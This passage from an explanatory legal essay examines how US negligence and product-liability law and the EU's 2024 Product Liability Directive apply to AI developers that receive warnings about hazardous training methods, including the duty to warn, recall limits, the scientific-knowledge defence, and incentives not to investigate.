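If a model is already on sale when the warning arrives, many US states impose a post-sale duty to warn. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, sets out this duty in section 10. A seller must warn if a reasonable seller would do so, which requires that four conditions all be met.

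| Condition | Model on the developer's servers | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| The seller knows, or reasonably should know, of a substantial risk of harm | A credible warning may be enough once the developer knows it used the method | The same |
| The seller can identify the people to warn and can assume they don't know of the risk | Usually easy, because customers have accounts | Often impossible, because anyone may hold a copy |
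| A warning can reach them, and they can act on it | The developer can show a notice at the next use | A public notice will reach only some users |
| The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning | An email costs little, so even a modest risk may justify one | Finding the users costs more |

The developer in the example probably meets all four conditions. The tenant isn't its customer, but the landlord is, and a notice could have led him to check the boiler himself. The developer's best reply is that one paper about another company's model didn't establish a substantial risk. States also differ over when they impose this duty.

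The duty to recall a product under section 11 is much narrower. It arises only if a government order under a statute or regulation specifically requires the recall, or if the seller voluntarily begins one. In either case, the seller is liable if it carries out the recall carelessly. A warning from a rival does not create this duty, and a cautious lawyer might advise against a voluntary recall.

Those limits make most sense for a manufacturer that no longer has the product, but a developer that hosts a model supplies it again every time someone uses it. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it keeps marketing a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan cites the case to show that negligence law can require a company to stop selling something. The tenant could argue that the developer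 was at fault for continuing to supply a dangerous model in June, which would avoid the narrow rule on recalls.

### The EU's new directive

In the European Union, the tenant would not have to prove carelessness. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. Older products remain under a 1985 directive that doesn't mention software.

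The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some losses of property and data. Only individuals can claim, so a company whose systems a model attacked would have to sue under other laws. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, which may protect some developers that publish weights.

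Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. It can't use that defence if the product was still under its control and the defect came from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that can still supply updates has control in this sense. A developer that hosts a model therefore remains responsible for faults it introduces later and for safety repairs it fails to make.

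Another company may have changed the model before it reached the landlord. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that a company that substantially modifies a model becomes a manufacturer under the directive and may be liable for defects. They suggest keeping the original version so that testers can tell whether a fault came from it or from the changes. In their view, the original developer generally isn't liable for problems caused only by how someone else applied the model, but it may be if it failed to warn about known limitations. A developer that keeps a hazard warning from its business customers could therefore lose one of its best arguments against liability.

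#### What a published warning does to the scientific defence

A manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. The new directive extends this test to the period in which the manufacturer keeps control of the product. The relevant knowledge is the most advanced that is accessible, even if the company's own staff didn't know it.

A published warning can therefore end the defence for a model that is already on sale. Suppose the developer released its model in January 2027, two months before the rival's paper came out. If someone was injured in February, the developer could argue that nobody yet knew how to find the fault. If someone was injured in June, the paper had been public for about three months and the developer still controlled the model, so it could argue only that the published method would not have revealed the fault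 in its own model.

An English case suggests even this argument may fail. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the High Court heard claims from patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Blood suppliers knew that some donations carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to identify them. The court held that the defence was unavailable once the risk was known, even if a supplier could not detect the infection in a particular bag. The court was interpreting the 1985 directive, and its judgment doesn't bind courts in the EU. But similar reasoning could apply to a developer that knows a training method is hazardous but has no reliable test for the harm.

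The law is less clear if the warning is secret. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice said that knowledge must be accessible to count. Its adviser in the case, Advocate General Tesauro, gave research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal as an example of inaccessible knowledge. A warning that companies share in confidence might be even less accessible. But a developer that had received the warning would be relying on a technicality if it argued that the warning was inaccessible, and courts have not yet decided whether that argument would succeed.

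Member states can also exclude the scientific defence, within limits, so the tenant's chances may depend on where she lives.

### Harm that a company can't afford

The worst AI accidents could cause more damage than any company could pay for. In such cases, the kind of liability affects how much reason a company has to be careful. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion. It can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Either accident would bankrupt it. If it were liable no matter how careful it had been, the additional $4 trillion of damage would cost it nothing. Under negligence law, it has some reason to choose the safer release, because it might avoid paying by showing that it was careful.

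This is a good argument for keeping negligence law for catastrophic hazards, but it also means that people harmed by a careful developer might get nothing. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States handled a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for a nuclear accident at the amount of insurance available to it. Victims can expect quick payment up to the cap, but the public bears any losses above it.

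### Why liability can reward not looking

The main criticism of relying on lawsuits is that they can discourage a company from investigating a warning. Ramakrishnan argues that a company already has a commercial reason not to test its product for dangers, because finding one may hurt its reputation. Liability gives it another reason. A careful investigation can help prove that the company acted reasonably, but it also creates documents that may help claimants show that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger. Proof that it knew can expose the company to punitive damages.

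Eight US states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, mainly alleging that it misled people about the safety of its products. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints cite OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face attack, and that Iowa's includes a separate count about the company's testing of autonomous agents. Other developers may conclude that they should publish less.

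Ramakrishnan thinks the problem could be worse in AI than in other industries. Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods face regulators that can require tests, reports and recalls. A US AI developer faces much weaker rules, so if it considers only its own interests, it has less reason to accept the legal risk of looking for problems. The new state laws and the EU's rules reduce this difference but don't remove it.

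A developer can save money by not looking for a fault if victims are unlikely to prove their case. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a fault that would cause $50 million of harm. Looking for the fault costs $200,000, and repairing it would cost $20 million. If the developer looks and repairs what it finds, its expected cost is $200,000 plus 10% of $20 million, or $2.2 million. If it doesn't look, and victims would have only a 20% chance of proving their case, its expected cost is 10% × 20% × $50 million, or $1 million. Not looking saves the developer an average of $1.2 million, but looking and repairing would prevent an average of $5 million of harm.

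If the repair cost only $5 million, looking would be cheaper for the developer as well, costing $700,000 on average. The developer therefore has the strongest incentive not to look when the technique is expensive to replace, such as a training method it has used in all its recent models.

Ramakrishnan argues that holding developers liable regardless of care would not solve the problem. Proof that a company knew of the danger would still bring punitive damages and larger awards for pain. Evidence about what caused the harm would become even more damaging, because a developer could no longer defend itself by showing that it had been careful. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers may have logs containing evidence that a criminal used the model in an attack, whereas if it publishes the weights, nobody may be able to prove which model the criminal used. Negligence law at least lets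 a court treat the riskier kind of release as careless.

### What could make looking worthwhile

In the example, investigating the warning costs the developer less than not investigating once the victims' chance of proving their case exceeds 44%. Several legal rules can raise that chance, and others can reduce what a company loses by investigating.

Courts can hold a company responsible for what it should have known (constructive knowledge). The post-sale duty to warn uses this standard, as did the court in *Lance*. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that manufacturers must keep up with scientific research and test their own products. Under such rules, a developer gains little by leaving a paper unread. But the claimant must still show what a proper investigation would have found, which can be difficult if the developer never ran the test or has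 deleted the records.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission has a more precise rule, in 16 CFR 1115.14. A company must report within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product has a potentially hazardous defect. If it isn't sure, it may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. After that, the Commission treats the company as knowing everything that a prompt and diligent investigation would have revealed. By contrast, reporting periods under the state AI laws can depend on when the developer discovers or confirms an incident.

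A similar rule for AI could take effect when a developer receives a credible warning. Ten working days might be enough for the developer to search its training records, but the rule should allow more time to reproduce the hazard.

The EU directive instead lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant has a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The duty covers only evidence that the manufacturer has, so a developer could still benefit from running no tests. But a court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. In the boiler case, the rival's paper and the false report together might be enough to show that a defect is likely.

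Ramakrishnan proposes a comparable rule for US negligence cases. If a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, or clearly fails to meet reasonable expectations of safety, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The tenant could show a breach without internal documents. She would still have to prove causation, and the developer could persuade the jury that it had been careful.

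A safe harbour would reduce the legal risk of investigating a warning. Ohio, for example, gives companies a defence against certain data breach claims if they have followed a recognised cybersecurity programme. A law could similarly spare AI developers from punitive damages over a hazard that they promptly investigated, reported and fixed. It should not protect a company merely for following a checklist, because a checklist can lag behind the evidence, as the tug industry did in adopting radio.

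US law already gives some protection to companies that make repairs. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, claimants can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent or the product defective. Without this rule, a company might hesitate to fix a fault for fear of seeming to admit it. But the rule doesn't cover a repair made between the warning and the accident, and courts often admit the internal investigation even when they exclude the repair. California's Supreme Court also held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version of the rule doesn't apply to strict product liability, which is one of the claims in *Raine*.

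Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about how existing law affects developers that document their work. They argue that voluntary standards already have legal force because US courts judge companies by reasonable practice as well as by custom, and they cite the 1932 tugboat decision. On this view, a court could treat a framework such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework as evidence of what a careful developer does, even though no law requires developers to follow it. They also argue that thorough documentation lowers liability for responsible developers. They cite nuclear security research, conducted with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good records of how a company manages risk can reduce its exposure and make insurance easier to get.

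Documentation probably helps a developer that finds a hazard and repairs it. Ramakrishnan is concerned about a developer that doesn't yet know whether it has the hazard and would find a repair very expensive. The nuclear research is weaker evidence about that case, because nuclear operators are closely regulated and have less freedom to avoid looking for hazards. General standards may also be of little help to a claimant if they don't cover how to respond to a rival's warning. They would have more effect in court if they stated, for example, that a developer should search its training records after any credible warning about a method it uses.

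Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits alone can't solve the problem, and that government bodies or independent experts need the power to check that developers are investigating risks properly. Mandatory audits are one way to do this, provided the auditor chooses which warnings to follow up. A company that chose for itself could leave out the warning that would be most expensive to confirm.
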